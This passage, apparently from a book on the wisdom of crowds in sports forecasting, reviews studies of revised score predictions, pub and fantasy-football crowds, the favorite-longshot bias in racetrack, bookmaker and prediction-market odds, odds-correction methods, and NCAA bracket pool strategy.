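Players changed about 6% of their forecasts. Singleton and colleagues left out 199 changes of more than two goals as probable typing errors. In 31 of these, a player had cut the away team's score by exactly eight goals, and 8 is directly above 0 on a phone keypad. That left 3,582 revisions.

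| | Exact score correct | Result correct | Game points per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts never revised | 9.3% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| Revised forecasts, first version | 9.2% | 35.2% | 0.76 |
| Revised forecasts, final version | 7.7% | 36.6% | 0.74 |

The figures for results cover only the 1,772 revisions that changed the predicted result as well as the score. They are low both before and after revision because players tended to revise their forecasts for matches that were hard to predict.

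If players had kept their original scores, about 330 of the 3,582 forecasts they revised would have been correct, instead of 276. Revised forecasts could be less accurate than others because weaker players revised more often or because difficult matches prompted more revisions. Singleton and colleagues therefore compared revised and unrevised forecasts by the same player, and then compared revised and unrevised forecasts of the same match. In both comparisons, the odds of a correct score were about 20% lower for revised forecasts. Before revision, those forecasts were about as accurate as the ones players left alone.

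The harm from changing predictions is mostly limited to exact scores. Players who changed the predicted result were right slightly more often afterwards, and changes lost the average player only about half a game point over the season, when the median player scored 301. The data therefore don't support a general rule against changing predictions.

Singleton and colleagues also measured how far the revisions overshot. In their working paper, when players raised the home team's forecast by one goal, the new forecast was too high by 0.74 of a goal on average, so the original would have been closer. When players lowered a forecast, they overshot by only about 0.2 of a goal, so those changes helped. In the journal version (Singleton, Reade and Brown, 2019), the loss of accuracy from raising forecasts was no longer statistically significant, so the difference between raising and lowering is less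 certain than the overall result.

Singleton and colleagues discuss several possible causes. Players may overreact to striking news, such as an injury to a leading scorer. They may stay anchored to their first forecast, so that a revision without real news is only random noise around it. They may also overthink a decision they had already made well. News seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the typical player made the last change about a minute after the first forecast. Anchoring normally leads people to adjust too little, but these players adjusted too much. The remaining explanation is over-analysis, which the researchers offer only as speculation.

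Part of the explanation may be that players like to predict goals. They predicted 0–0 in 1.5% of forecasts and 2–1 in 15.1%, though each score occurred in 8.4% of matches. When revising, they raised the home team's goals 1,274 times and lowered them 802 times. Changing 1–1 to 2–1 replaces a score that occurred in 11.8% of that season's matches with a less common one. Such changes would reduce the number of exact scores a player gets right without making the predicted results less accurate.

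### The Bristol pub game

Allen and Webber (2025), in *Consensus, Diversity and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, ran a game in two pubs in Bristol, which has never had a Premier League club. Customers predicted the final positions of all 20 Premier League clubs, and each entry's score was the sum of its squared errors. Placing Chelsea 5th when they finish 10th adds 25 points. A perfect entry scores zero, and a random order would score 1,330 on average. There were 33 entries in 2018–19 and 39 in 2019–20.

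Allen and Webber compared the drinkers with bookmakers and with pundits, a group that included journalists, websites and a few computer models. For the bookmakers' forecast, they ranked the clubs by their average odds of winning the title, because few bookmakers offer odds on a club finishing, say, 11th.

| Season | Group | Average entry | Average positions | Average positions put in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
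| 2018–19 | Pub A | 258 | 114 | 128 |
| 2018–19 | Pub B | 269 | 171 | 220 |
| 2018–19 | Pundits | 230 | 134 | 156 |
| 2018–19 | Bookmakers | – | – | 96 |
| 2019–20 | Pub A | 416 | 327 | 378 |
| 2019–20 | Pub B | 402 | 322 | 394 |
| 2019–20 | Pundits | 370 | 319 | about 365 |
| 2019–20 | Bookmakers | – | – | 340 |

Allen and Webber compared the average entry with the bookmakers' ranking and concluded that the experts had won. That comparison favors the bookmakers, because their ranking pools the odds of more than 20 firms, while each entry comes from one person. If the crowd's average positions are used instead, both pubs and the pundits beat the bookmakers in 2019–20.

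But squared error rewards moving uncertain clubs towards the middle, which average positions can do more freely because they can put a club 11.4th, while the bookmakers' ranking has only whole positions from 1 to 20. The last column therefore ranks the clubs by each group's averages, as Allen and Webber did for pub B in 2019–20. On that basis the bookmakers came first in both seasons. The drinkers also had the advantage of entering after four or five games, whereas the odds dated from before the season began.

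The lead is modest, and two seasons are a small sample, so one club can affect the scores a lot. Every group predicted that Sheffield United would finish 19th or 20th in 2019–20, but the club finished ninth, and that error alone gave each group a penalty of at least 100 points.

In a group of 20, somebody will usually beat the crowd, by luck if not by skill. Allen and Webber also count this against the crowd, but it matters more whether anyone could have identified that person beforehand.

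### The whole crowd or its best members?

Brown and Reade tested whether they could identify the best tipsters in advance. For each event, they classed tipsters as experienced if they had posted more tips than the median tipster on that event, and as skilled if their past returns were above the median. Following the majority of either group earned slightly less than following the majority of all tipsters.

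In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri reached the opposite conclusion using data from Fantasy Premier League, a game in which people pick squads of real players and score points for how those players perform. Each week, each participant names one squad member as captain, whose points count double. They treated this choice as a vote for the player who would do best that week.

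They predicted each manager's skill from the number of seasons played and the manager's rank in those seasons, using only data from before 2012–13. They then ranked 61,635 managers held out of the model's training data by predicted skill. For any group of managers, they found the most popular captain each week and added up those captains' points over the 38 weeks of 2012–13.

| Source of the weekly captain | Points over the season |
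|---|---|
| One random manager | 212 |
| One random manager from the top 10,000 | 245 |
| One random manager from the top 100 | 277 |
| Most popular choice of all 61,635 | about 280 |
| One random manager from the top 10 | 302 |
| Most popular choice of the top 10,000, or of any smaller top group | over 300 |

The combined vote of the top 10,000 managers beat 93% of those managers individually. A group of 30 random managers did about as well as all 61,635, so beyond 30 managers the choice of members mattered more than their number.

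Goldstein and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which managers choose between two players. The *m*th best manager is right with probability

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.98ᵐ⁻¹.

The best manager is right 80% of the time, the 60th about 59% and the 100th about 54%. If each has one vote, the majority is most accurate with the top 61 managers. Those ranked lower are still right slightly more than half the time, but their votes dilute those of the better managers. With thousands of voters, the majority is less accurate than the best manager alone.

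The two studies measured skill very differently. A fantasy manager's past rank summarizes whole seasons of decisions, and it predicted later scores well. Managers ranked a tenth of the field higher scored about 25 more points the next season, and the top tenth gained more than 50. A tipster's past return is mostly noise. Members in Brown and Reade's sample posted about 360 tips each on average. With a standard deviation of 100 percentage points per bet, a typical record is uncertain by about five percentage points. That is more than the gap between the best and worst strategies in their study, so many of their "skilled" tipsters were probably lucky.

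Group size also matters. Reducing a crowd of 61,635 managers to 10,000 loses almost none of the benefit of averaging. On Oddsportal, removing the less skilled tipsters may leave an event that had three tips with only one or two, so any gain in skill has to make up for the lost averaging.

The tasks also reward different kinds of knowledge. A fantasy manager can do well by following public news about fixtures and injuries, which many casual players ignore. Odds already reflect nearly all of this news, so a tipster has to know something more, and there is less room for some tipsters to be reliably better than others. Captain choices are also an imperfect vote, because managers can choose only from their own squads. Better managers may own better players, and a poor manager may choose the wrong captain only because the right player was not in the squad.

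The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Brown and Reade found no statistically significant difference between the whole crowd and the selected groups, so the selected tipsters could have been a little better. Goldstein and colleagues' result comes from a single season, and a captain can earn 20 points in a few good weeks. Groups of different sizes also share many members, so they did not all pass 300 independently. In ProbabilityFootball, too, selecting the entrants with the best records so far helped in one season and hurt in the next.

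## Racetrack and bookmaker odds: the favorite-longshot bias

NFL fans lean towards favorites when they bet against the point spread, but people who bet on horses make the opposite mistake. They bet too much on horses with little chance of winning and too little on the likely winners, a pattern economists call the favorite-longshot bias. Anyone who reads the biased odds as forecasts will therefore overestimate the chances of longshots and underestimate those of favorites.

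### Who sets the odds

American racetracks use the pari-mutuel system, in which the bettors' money sets the odds. Suppose bettors stake $6,000 on horse A, $3,000 on B and $1,000 on C, and the track keeps 15%, called the take. That leaves $8,500 for the winners, so each dollar on the winning horse pays back $1.42 if A wins, $2.83 if B wins and $8.50 if C wins.

Dividing the inverse of each payout by the sum of the inverses gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the shares of the money bet on each horse. A horse's implied probability is therefore its share of the pool. The track doesn't have to forecast anything, and it earns the same 15% whichever horse wins.

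A bookmaker who offers fixed odds can lose money, depending on the result, and so needs a forecast. The bookmaker can also charge a larger margin on some results than on others. Racing odds usually give the profit rather than the full payout, so 4/1 means a $4 profit on a $1 bet, or decimal odds of 5.00.

### Measuring the bias

If a bet wins with probability *p*, its expected return per dollar is

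*p* × decimal odds − 1.

If the money bet in a pari-mutuel pool matched the horses' true chances, every horse would have the same expected return, a loss equal to the track's take. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) found that returns were far from equal in American races from 1992 to 2001.

| Bet | Average return per dollar |
|---|---|
| The favorite in every race | −5.5% |
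| Horses at 4/1 to 9/1 | about −18% |
| A horse picked at random | −23% |
| Horses at 100/1 or longer | −61% |

A long shot at exactly 100/1 pays $101 for each dollar bet on it if it wins. The average return on such horses is −61%, so they win 0.39/101 of the time, or about once in 260 races. The take in these races was between 15% and 22% of the pool. If it was 18%, the horse's share of the pool was 0.82/101, or 0.8%, about twice its actual chance of winning.

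A favorite at 2/1 pays $3 on a $1 bet. With a return of −5.5%, it wins 0.945/3 of the time, or 31.5%, but its share of the pool is only 0.82/3, or 27.3%. Betting on favorites still loses money, but much less than the track's take, because people who back long shots lose more than the take.

A bet on a random horse loses more than the take for the same reason. Bettors as a group lose exactly the take, but they put less of their money on long shots than someone picking horses at random would.

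### From 1,386 races to 6.4 million starts

Researchers have known about the bias since 1949, when Griffith's *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* compared the odds on horses with how often they won. Griffith corrected the odds for an average take of 13% and for the track's rounding down of payouts, then grouped horses by the corrected odds, which included the returned stake. If the odds are right, the number of winners in a group times the odds should equal the number of horses. For example, 10 of 60 horses at odds of 6 should win.

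Griffith used data from 1,386 races in 1947, but for some odds groups tallied only 519 of them and scaled up the counts. Favorites won more often than their odds implied, and long shots won less often. The odds matched the results at about 6.1, or a probability of 16%. Griffith thought the odds were right on average, and was as impressed by the bettors' skill as by their mistake.

Griffith then repeated the study on the races of August 1934, when bettors had much less money, and found nearly the same curves, with a crossover at 18%. In a laboratory experiment published in 1948, Preston and Baratta had also found that people overvalued small probabilities and undervalued large ones, so Griffith suggested that the error was general. *A Footnote on Horse Race Betting* (Griffith, 2008), a reprint of a later note, reports that McGlothlin repeated the study in 1956 and confirmed the result.

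Snowberg and Wolfers had far more data, 6,403,712 starts in 865,934 races. They dropped races with problems such as dead heats, which left about 5.6 million starts. They also examined 2,725,000 starts in Australia and 380,000 in Britain, where the bias looked much the same. Their curve for the United States was close to the curves from studies going back to Griffith's.

Two earlier findings also did not appear in the larger sample. Some researchers had reported that bets on extreme favorites made a profit, but Snowberg and Wolfers found no odds at which simple bets were profitable. Others had reported that losing bettors backed even more long shots in the last race of the day to try to recover their money, but in the new data, returns in the last race were not significantly different from those in other races.

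### What could cause it

Economists have long explained the bias by saying that bettors like risk. Someone who values a chance of winning $100 at more than a hundred times the same chance of winning $1 will accept a worse average return on a long shot, even if they judge its chances perfectly. Other versions of this explanation cite the fun of holding a ticket on a long shot or bragging rights after a big win. They all predict that the loss in average return depends on the size of the payout, so bets with equally long odds should have equally bad returns, whatever kind of bet they are.

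Psychologists prefer the explanation that people misjudge small probabilities. They treat a tiny chance as if it were merely small, and a very likely event as if it were less certain than it is. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted a standard curve of this kind to their data, in which bettors act as though a probability *p* were *w*, where

−ln *w* = (−ln *p*)^0.928.

On this curve, bettors treat a 1% chance as 1.6%, a 50% chance as 49% and a 90% chance as 88%. These errors are small, but overestimating a 1% chance by 0.6 percentage points is enough to make it a bad bet. If misjudgment causes the bias, the penalty should depend on the chances bettors think about, rather than on the payout. Bettors may also make this error because they excuse some of their losses as flukes, and so overrate the horses that lose most often.

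The economist Hyun Song Shin attributed the bias to bookmakers protecting themselves against insiders. A bookmaker who fears that some customers already know the winner has most to lose on long shots, because an insider's $1 bet costs the bookmaker $50 at 50/1 and $1 at even money. The bookmaker therefore shortens the odds on long shots most. This explanation predicts a bias wherever bookmakers face insiders, and a larger one where there are more insiders. It doesn't explain the bias in American pools, where insiders cost the track nothing. In Snowberg and Wolfers' data, the bias was about as strong in those pools as in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds.

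Bookmakers may also charge uneven margins for reasons unrelated to insiders. Goto and colleagues assume that the number of bets on a result is proportional to its inverse odds. Unlikely results then attract fewer bets, so the bookmaker is less certain of making a profit on them. A bookmaker who wants to be equally confident of a profit on every result will therefore add a proportionally larger margin to long shots.

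The bias differs between firms, as it should if pricing policy matters. Goto and colleagues raised the inverse odds of each match to a power, rescaled them to sum to 1, and found the power that best fitted 90,014 results. A power of 1 means no bias, and higher powers mean more bias.

| Bookmaker | Fitted power |
|---|---|
| Pinnacle | 1.06 |
| Bet365 | 1.08 |
| Bet&Win | 1.12 |
| William Hill | 1.12 |
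| Interwetten | 1.15 |

These firms were pricing much the same soccer matches, so the differences probably come from the firms or their customers. But a bookmaker can charge more on long shots only if people still bet on them, so one of the other explanations is probably needed as well to account for uneven margins.

### The test with compound bets

Data on win bets cannot show whether bettors love risk or misjudge the chances of winning, because either explanation alone could account for any pattern of returns. Earlier economists who tried to separate the two using win bets disagreed, with Jullien and Salanié favoring misjudgment and Gandhi favoring a taste for risk.

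Snowberg and Wolfers estimated each model from win bets alone, then tested which one better predicted the odds on compound bets in the same races. The compound bets were exactas (the first two horses in order), quinellas (the first two in either order) and trifectas (the first three in order).

In the misjudgment model, bettors act as though horse A, at 4/1, wins 1 time in 5 and horse B, at 9/1, wins 1 time in 10. The model treats second place as a new race among the remaining horses, so if A wins, B's chance of finishing second is 0.1/(1 − 0.2), or 12.5%. Bettors multiply this by A's chance of winning to get 0.2 × 0.125 = 2.5%, which corresponds to odds of 39/1. For B first and A second, the same steps give 0.1 × 0.222 = 2.2%, or 44/1. The two probabilities add up to 4.7%, so the quinella, a bet on A and B finishing first and second in either order, should pay about 20/1.

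The average odds in the data were 39/1, 44/1 and 20/1. People who love risk would accept worse odds for a ticket that pays about 40 times the stake. The simple risk-loving curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to the win bets predicts odds of only about 33/1 and 36/1 for the two exactas.

The full results are less clear-cut than this example. The table shows each model's average error as a percentage of the actual price, and how often the misjudgment model was closer.

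| Bet | Number | Error, love of risk | Error, misjudgment | Misjudgment closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

Treating second place as a new race is questionable, because a heavy favorite that doesn't win may be injured and finish last. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore repeated the test using how often horses at given odds had actually finished second. The misjudgment model was still closer on 57.1% of exactas and 69.6% of trifectas, but on only 51.3% of quinellas.

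Another test avoids the problem of second place. For 60,288 races, Snowberg and Wolfers used each model to predict which of the first two finishers had won, given the odds on the winning exacta and quinella. The misjudgment model's predictions correlated positively with the results, and the risk-loving model's correlated negatively. Under the risk-loving model, long exacta odds include a large penalty for risk, so the model underestimates the chance of whichever order occurred.

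This is good evidence against the theory that bettors simply like big payouts, but "misjudgment" covers more than mistaken beliefs. A bettor who knows that a horse has a 1% chance may still give that chance extra weight, which would produce the same odds. Bettors could also misjudge chances and still price compound bets like risk lovers, if they first worked out the chance of the whole combination and then misjudged that number. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that their result counts against any theory in which bettors treat a compound bet as one simple gamble, so their evidence is as much about how bettors break up a problem as why they like long shots.

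Both models also fit poorly for horses with very long odds. All the compound bets came from American pari-mutuel pools, so the test cannot show how much of the bias in fixed odds comes from bookmakers' margins.

### Where the bias is weak, missing or reversed

The bias is common in horse racing but not universal. Busche and Hall found none in 2,653 races in Hong Kong, and Busche found none in another 2,690 races there and 1,738 in Japan. Some researchers have found the opposite pattern in bookmakers' odds on baseball and ice hockey, where favorites were the worse bets. Draws in soccer are usually unlikely results, but Goto and colleagues' data suggest that the odds on them are less biased than the odds on unlikely winners.

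Brown and Yang (2018), in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, tested whether the bias fades when more people bet, since more of them might notice mispriced odds. They studied the Queen's Club tennis tournament, held in London every June. In even years it coincides with soccer's World Cup or European Championship, which draws bettors away. They used over 13 million prices, recorded every second on the betting exchange Betfair, from 271 matches between 2008 and 2013. Trades before matches were 18% less frequent in the even years, although the size of a typical trade hardly changed.

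| Prices before the match | Odd years, larger crowd | Even years, smaller crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.331 | 0.373 |
| Chance that a random winner had a higher probability than a random loser | 89% | 80% |
| Slope of results on implied probability (1 = no bias) | 1.358 | 1.079 |

The larger crowd's prices forecast better but were more biased by the usual measure. According to the fitted lines, players the market gave an 80% chance won about 91% of the time in the odd years and 83% in the even ones. Prices during matches showed the same pattern. The results fit the distinction between discrimination and calibration, since a crowd can get better at separating winners from losers while still pricing the likely winners too low.

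Brown and Yang conclude that larger crowds make prices more accurate. But the number of matches is small, and thousands of prices from one match share a single result. If favorites happened to win unusually often in the odd years, that alone would lower the error, widen the gap between winners and losers, and raise the slope. Brown and Yang checked that the players' rankings did not differ between odd and even years, but this cannot rule out luck. Their standard errors also treat the two players in a match as separate cases, although one wins exactly when the other loses.

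### Kalshi and Polymarket

Since 2025, Americans have been able to bet on sports through Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Such an exchange has no bookmaker, so bookmaker margins can't cause a favorite-longshot bias there.

The bias still appears in the 313,972 prices that Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected for *Makers and Takers* from 46,282 Kalshi contracts on all subjects up to April 2025. People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The two sides of a contract together pay what the winner collects, so the average dollar breaks even before fees. But the average *contract* lost 20%, because many contracts are cheap and cheap ones lose a large share of their price.

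Bürgi and colleagues also separated "makers", who post an offer and wait, from "takers", who accept one. Makers lost 9.6% per contract on average and takers 31.5%, and both did worst on cheap contracts. Their model, in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances, can reproduce these patterns. The bias was about as large in heavily traded markets as in most others. It was weaker in 2025 than in 2024, though the difference was not clear-cut. Very little of this evidence concerns sport, which Kalshi had only just started to offer.

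For sport, the best evidence on calibration by price comes from Le (2026), *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*. Le used trades up to the end of 2025, including 43.2 million on Kalshi's sports contracts, and fitted a line to the log odds of the results and the prices. A slope of 1 means good calibration, and a slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. The last two columns convert the slopes into probabilities, assuming no general tilt towards "yes" or "no".

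| Time before the contract closes | Slope, Kalshi sports | True chance at 10 cents | True chance at 70 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 hours | 0.90 | 12% | 68% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 1.05 | 9% | 71% |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.24 | 6% | 74% |
| Over 1 month | 1.74 | 2% | 81% |

Prices within two days of the result are close to the true chances, but prices more than a month ahead show a strong favorite-longshot bias. This may be partly because buyers' money is tied up until the event, which makes a near-certain contract unattractive at close to its full value. On Polymarket, the average slope for sport was 1.06, which implies that a 70-cent contract has about a 71% chance of winning. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, and Bürgi and colleagues found the worst losses among the cheapest contracts, so slopes near 1 in sport do not show that 2-cent contracts are fairly priced.

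*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) includes the cheapest contracts in its analysis of 588 million Polymarket trades between November 2022 and March 2026. With every dollar weighted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and those at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. The loss on cheap contracts depends so heavily on a few large markets that its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

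The result also depends on how one groups the contracts. An event such as a presidential election can have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate, and nearly all of them lose. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each contract equal weight, purchases of cheap contracts lost 6.3%. When they combined the contracts on each event and gave each event equal weight, these purchases gained 4.1%. The loss on long shots came mostly from events with many contracts and from those that attracted the most money.

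The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sport, where cheap contracts made money whether the researchers weighted contracts or dollars equally. If everyone simply misjudged small probabilities, the bias should appear in every subject. Sports traders can compare Polymarket's prices with bookmakers' odds, which may keep the prices in line. The tenth of accounts that had bought the most long shots made 26.6% of the next month's cheap purchases but did no worse on them than other buyers, so the losses outside sport did not come from a group of especially bad gamblers.

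In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied prices during games, using 23 million trades on the winners of NBA, baseball and ice hockey games on Kalshi between March and May 2026. Calibration was good for most of each game but poor in the last ten minutes, when ice hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing bets pay too much for the other side as insurance. But which trades fall in the last ten minutes is known only after the game ends. If the trailing team ties the game and forces overtime, the trades made just before the tie no longer count as being in the last ten minutes. Sorting trades this way excludes many comebacks, which may explain much of the pattern.

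Moshrefi also looked at parlays, bets that win only if several teams all win. If two independent contracts each cost 60 cents, a parlay on both should be worth 36 cents. Kalshi's parlays across different games cost more than the product of the individual prices, and the excess grew with the number of games, even when those prices were well calibrated. A parlay can combine favorites into a long shot, so a buyer can overpay as they would for a long shot without backing an unlikely team.

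Neither exchange prices nor bookmakers' odds are clearly the better forecasts. *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks* (Cotti, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, compares the exchange Kalshi with the bookmaker DraftKings on 285 NFL games in the 2025–26 season, at three points in the week before each game. Kalshi had a slightly better Brier score, but the difference was marginally significant and largely disappeared once Cotti allowed for how the two platforms spread their quoted probabilities. Both platforms became less accurate as the game approached. New information should not make good forecasts worse, so this was probably luck in a single season. Polymarket, another exchange, did worse than the average of seven bookmakers on the same number of games that season, though the timing of the prices may explain the difference.

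### Correcting the odds

To convert odds to probabilities, an analyst has to remove both the margin and the bias. The proportional method, which divides the inverse odds by their sum, removes only the margin. Other methods reduce the probabilities of long shots by more, and the difference is clearest in a one-sided match. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.20 on a home win, 7.00 on a draw and 15.00 on an away win. The inverses are 0.833, 0.143 and 0.067, which add up to 1.043.

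In this match, the power method raises the inverse odds to a power of about 1.075 so that they sum to 1: 0.833^1.075 + 0.143^1.075 + 0.067^1.075 = 0.822 + 0.124 + 0.054 = 1.

Shin's method assumes that a share *z* of the money comes from insiders who know the result. If *q* is the inverse odds of a result and *S* is the sum of the inverses, the probability is

[√(*z*² + 4(1 − *z*)*q*²/*S*) − *z*] / [2(1 − *z*)],

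and the analyst tries values of *z* until the probabilities sum to 1. In this match *z* is about 0.022, so the odds look as they would if 2.2% of the money came from insiders.

Goto and colleagues base their own method on their account of uneven margins. They subtract from each result's inverse odds an amount proportional to √(1 − *q*), which is larger for unlikely results. The amounts here are 0.008, 0.017 and 0.018.

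| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win | Implied return on a bet on the away team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 79.9% | 13.7% | 6.4% | −4% |
| Shin | 81.4% | 13.0% | 5.6% | −17% |
| Power | 82.2% | 12.4% | 5.4% | −18% |
| Goto and colleagues | 82.6% | 12.6% | 4.9% | −27% |

The methods differ by less than three percentage points on the favorite, but the proportional estimate of the away team's chance is almost a third higher than the lowest estimate. Someone using the odds to judge a forecaster who gave an upset a 5% chance would reach different conclusions depending on the method.

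Over many matches, correcting the bias helps a little, mostly where the bias is largest. In Goto and colleagues' data, the power method improved the average logarithmic score by 0.0012 at Interwetten, whose odds were the most biased, and by 0.0002 at Pinnacle, whose odds were the least biased. Goto and colleagues' method scored best at three of the five bookmakers, and the power method scored best at the other two, Bet365 and William Hill. Shin's method was close behind both. Its assumption about insiders may be false, but it can still correct the bias because it shifts probability from long shots to favorites.

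Goto and colleagues found that all three corrections tended to predict too few draws, while the uncorrected proportional method predicted about the right number at all five bookmakers. This would be expected if the odds on draws are less biased than the odds on unlikely winners.

These methods also infer the size of the bias from the size of the margin, which can cause large errors when the margin has another cause. In the pool with 60%, 30% and 10% of the money on its three horses, the track's 15% take produces a large overround, and the power method turns the shares into 65%, 28% and 7%. Based on Snowberg and Wolfers' curve for American races, the horses' chances would be about 62%, 30% and 9%. For a racetrack, it is better to start from each horse's share of the pool and correct it using past results. On an exchange, the margin can be close to zero, so these methods would leave prices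 almost unchanged, even a month before the event, when Le found that they needed the most correction.

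## NCAA basketball bracket pools

Every March, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) holds a knockout tournament for American college basketball teams, and millions of people try to predict every result before the tournament starts. Many enter their predictions in a bracket pool, which usually collects a small fee from each entrant and pays most of the money to the top few entries. As in racetrack betting, the value of a pick depends on how many other people made it.

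### The bracket

A committee divides 64 teams into four regions and ranks, or seeds, the teams in each region from 1 (the strongest) to 16. In the first round, No. 1 plays No. 16, No. 2 plays No. 15, and so on. Every team except the champion loses once, so there are 63 games.

Bracket pools usually double the points for a correct pick each round, according to *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (Decary, Bergman and colleagues, 2024). Decary and colleagues also counted the upsets, or wins by the worse-seeded team, from 1985 to 2023.

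| Round | Games | Points per correct pick | Average number of upsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 8.29 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.76 |
| 5 (semifinals) | 2 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 6 (final) | 1 | 32 | 0.18 |

Each round is worth 32 points, so a perfect bracket scores 192, or 1,920 at ESPN, which multiplies all points by ten. Anyone who picks the right champion gets at least 63 points, because their bracket also has that team winning its five earlier games.

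A 2019 survey for the American Gaming Association, a casino industry group, estimated that more than 40 million Americans filled out 149 million brackets that year. ESPN's free contest alone drew a record 26,567,887 men's brackets in 2026 (Sweeney, *Illini to the Final Four… of Brackets*). There are 2⁶³, or about 9.2 quintillion, ways to fill out a bracket.

Someone who picked winners by tossing a coin would get about 21 games right, as Kaplan and Garstka (2001) show in *March Madness and the Office Pool*. A team picked to win in round *r* must win *r* games in a row, which has a chance of 1/2ʳ if every game is a toss-up. Summing over the rounds gives 32/2 + 16/4 + 8/8 + 4/16 + 2/32 + 1/64 = 21.3.

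Always picking the better seed does much better and is hard to improve on. Kaplan and Garstka built three models, from regular-season results, a published team rating and Las Vegas odds, and tested them on 188 games from the 1998 and 1999 NCAA tournaments and a smaller tournament, the NIT. Picking the better seed gave 106 correct winners, and the models gave between 108 and 111.

### Picking upsets at the usual rate

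Few entrants pick the better seed in every game. *Match madness* (McCrea and Hirt, 2008) found that entrants pick upsets about as often as upsets have happened in the past, but do no better than chance at predicting which games will be upsets. Psychologists call this habit probability matching.

Games between No. 5 and No. 12 seeds are a popular place to look for an upset. Suppose the No. 12 seed wins 35% of them. An entrant who picks the No. 12 seed in 35% of these games, with no skill at telling them apart, will be right

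0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5%

of the time. Someone who always picks the No. 5 seed will be right 65% of the time.

Each tournament has four such games, so the chance of at least one upset among them is 82%. A bracket that picks no upsets is therefore probably wrong about at least one of the games. But any particular upset has only a 35% chance, so picking one lowers the expected number of correct picks in the four games from 2.6 to 2.3.

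McCrea and Hirt compared this pattern with the first-round picks of more than 3 million ESPN entries. *NCAA hoops* (Gruver, 2010) reports that the entrants averaged 75.2% correct in 2004 and 72.9% in 2005, while always picking the better seed would have been right 87.5% and 75% of the time. Over 32 games, the average entrant therefore got about four fewer games right than the seeding method in 2004 and less than one fewer in 2005. Upsets happen in about 26% of first-round games, and someone who picked that many upsets at random would get only about 62% of games right. The entrants did better, presumably because they picked most of their upsets in games between teams with similar seeds.

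McCrea and Hirt asked people who had passed a test of basketball knowledge to fill out brackets, and on average they did no better than they would have by picking the higher seeds. The seeds already reflect most of the useful information, such as a team's record and the strength of its opponents. In other experiments, described in the Indiana University press release *'Match' Madness* (2010), people matched probabilities more often when predicting social behavior than when predicting random events. McCrea and Hirt conclude that fans think game results are predictable and overrate their own ability to predict them.

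In the magazine *Significance*, Tom Adams, who writes about bracket strategy, describes two studies. Kiesler and colleagues found that people with moderate basketball knowledge picked winners best and the most knowledgeable picked them worst, because experts relied on details and neglected teams' past performance. Halberstadt and Levine asked self-described experts to predict the eight third-round games in 1995 and 1996. Those told to trust their intuition were right 70.4% of the time, against 65.2% for those who had to list reasons. The betting market's favorites won 78.1% of the games. The gap between the two groups is less than half a game per person. All the forecasts concern the same 16 games, so the market's lead over both groups may not hold in other years.

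### The bracket with the most points and the bracket that wins

McCrea and Hirt judged entrants by how many games they picked correctly, but a pool pays only the top few. Someone who follows the seeds will usually finish above average but seldom first, because some upsets always happen and somebody in a large pool will have picked the right ones.

Suppose 100 people each pay $1 into a pool and the best entry wins all of it. For simplicity, assume that the winner always comes from those who picked the right champion, and that each of them is equally likely to have done best in the other games.

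| Champion picked | Chance of winning the title | Entries that picked it | Expected winnings per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favorite | 40% | 60 | $0.67 |
| One outsider | 15% | 5 | $3.00 |
| All other teams | 45% | 35 | $1.29 |

The favorite is the best pick for points. But an entrant who picks it shares a 40% chance with 59 other people, while an entrant who picks the outsider shares a 15% chance with four others. The second entrant's expected winnings are 4.5 times as large. If only a few people had picked the favorite, it would have the higher expected winnings.

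*March madness?* (Metrick, 1996) compared the champions that people picked in actual pools with the chances implied by the betting market, and found that entrants picked the favorites and their local team too often. McCrea and Hirt found too many upset picks, but in earlier rounds. According to Adams, most people pick too many upsets in the early rounds, where they gain little by being right, and pick a favorite as champion too often. In pools without bonus points for upsets, Adams recommends picking a mild outsider as champion and the favorite in nearly every other game.

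*Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools* (Clair and Letscher, 2007) models how other entrants pick to find the entry with the highest expected return. That return is often orders of magnitude higher than the return on the entry with the highest expected score. The advantage is largest in big pools. With few rivals, an entrant doesn't have to stand out as much, and a bracket of favorites may be good enough. *How to Win Your March Madness Bracket With Analytics‑Driven Strategies* (Kobland, 2026) also advises fans to adapt their picks to the size and format of the pool.

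Such estimates depend on the model being right about both the teams' chances and the rivals' picks. Adams checked them against the 2008 to 2017 results of a real pool with about 200 entries a year. He simulated adding 100 optimized entries at $5 each to each year's pool. They would have made an average profit of $263 a year, a return of 53%. They would have won about half of the prize money with about a third of the entries.

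The model had predicted a return of 72%. The results also had a standard deviation of $396 a year, so the ten-year average has a standard error of about $125, and the true average could be close to zero. The two losing years were the years Connecticut, the local favorite, won the title, and in one of them none of the 100 entries won anything.

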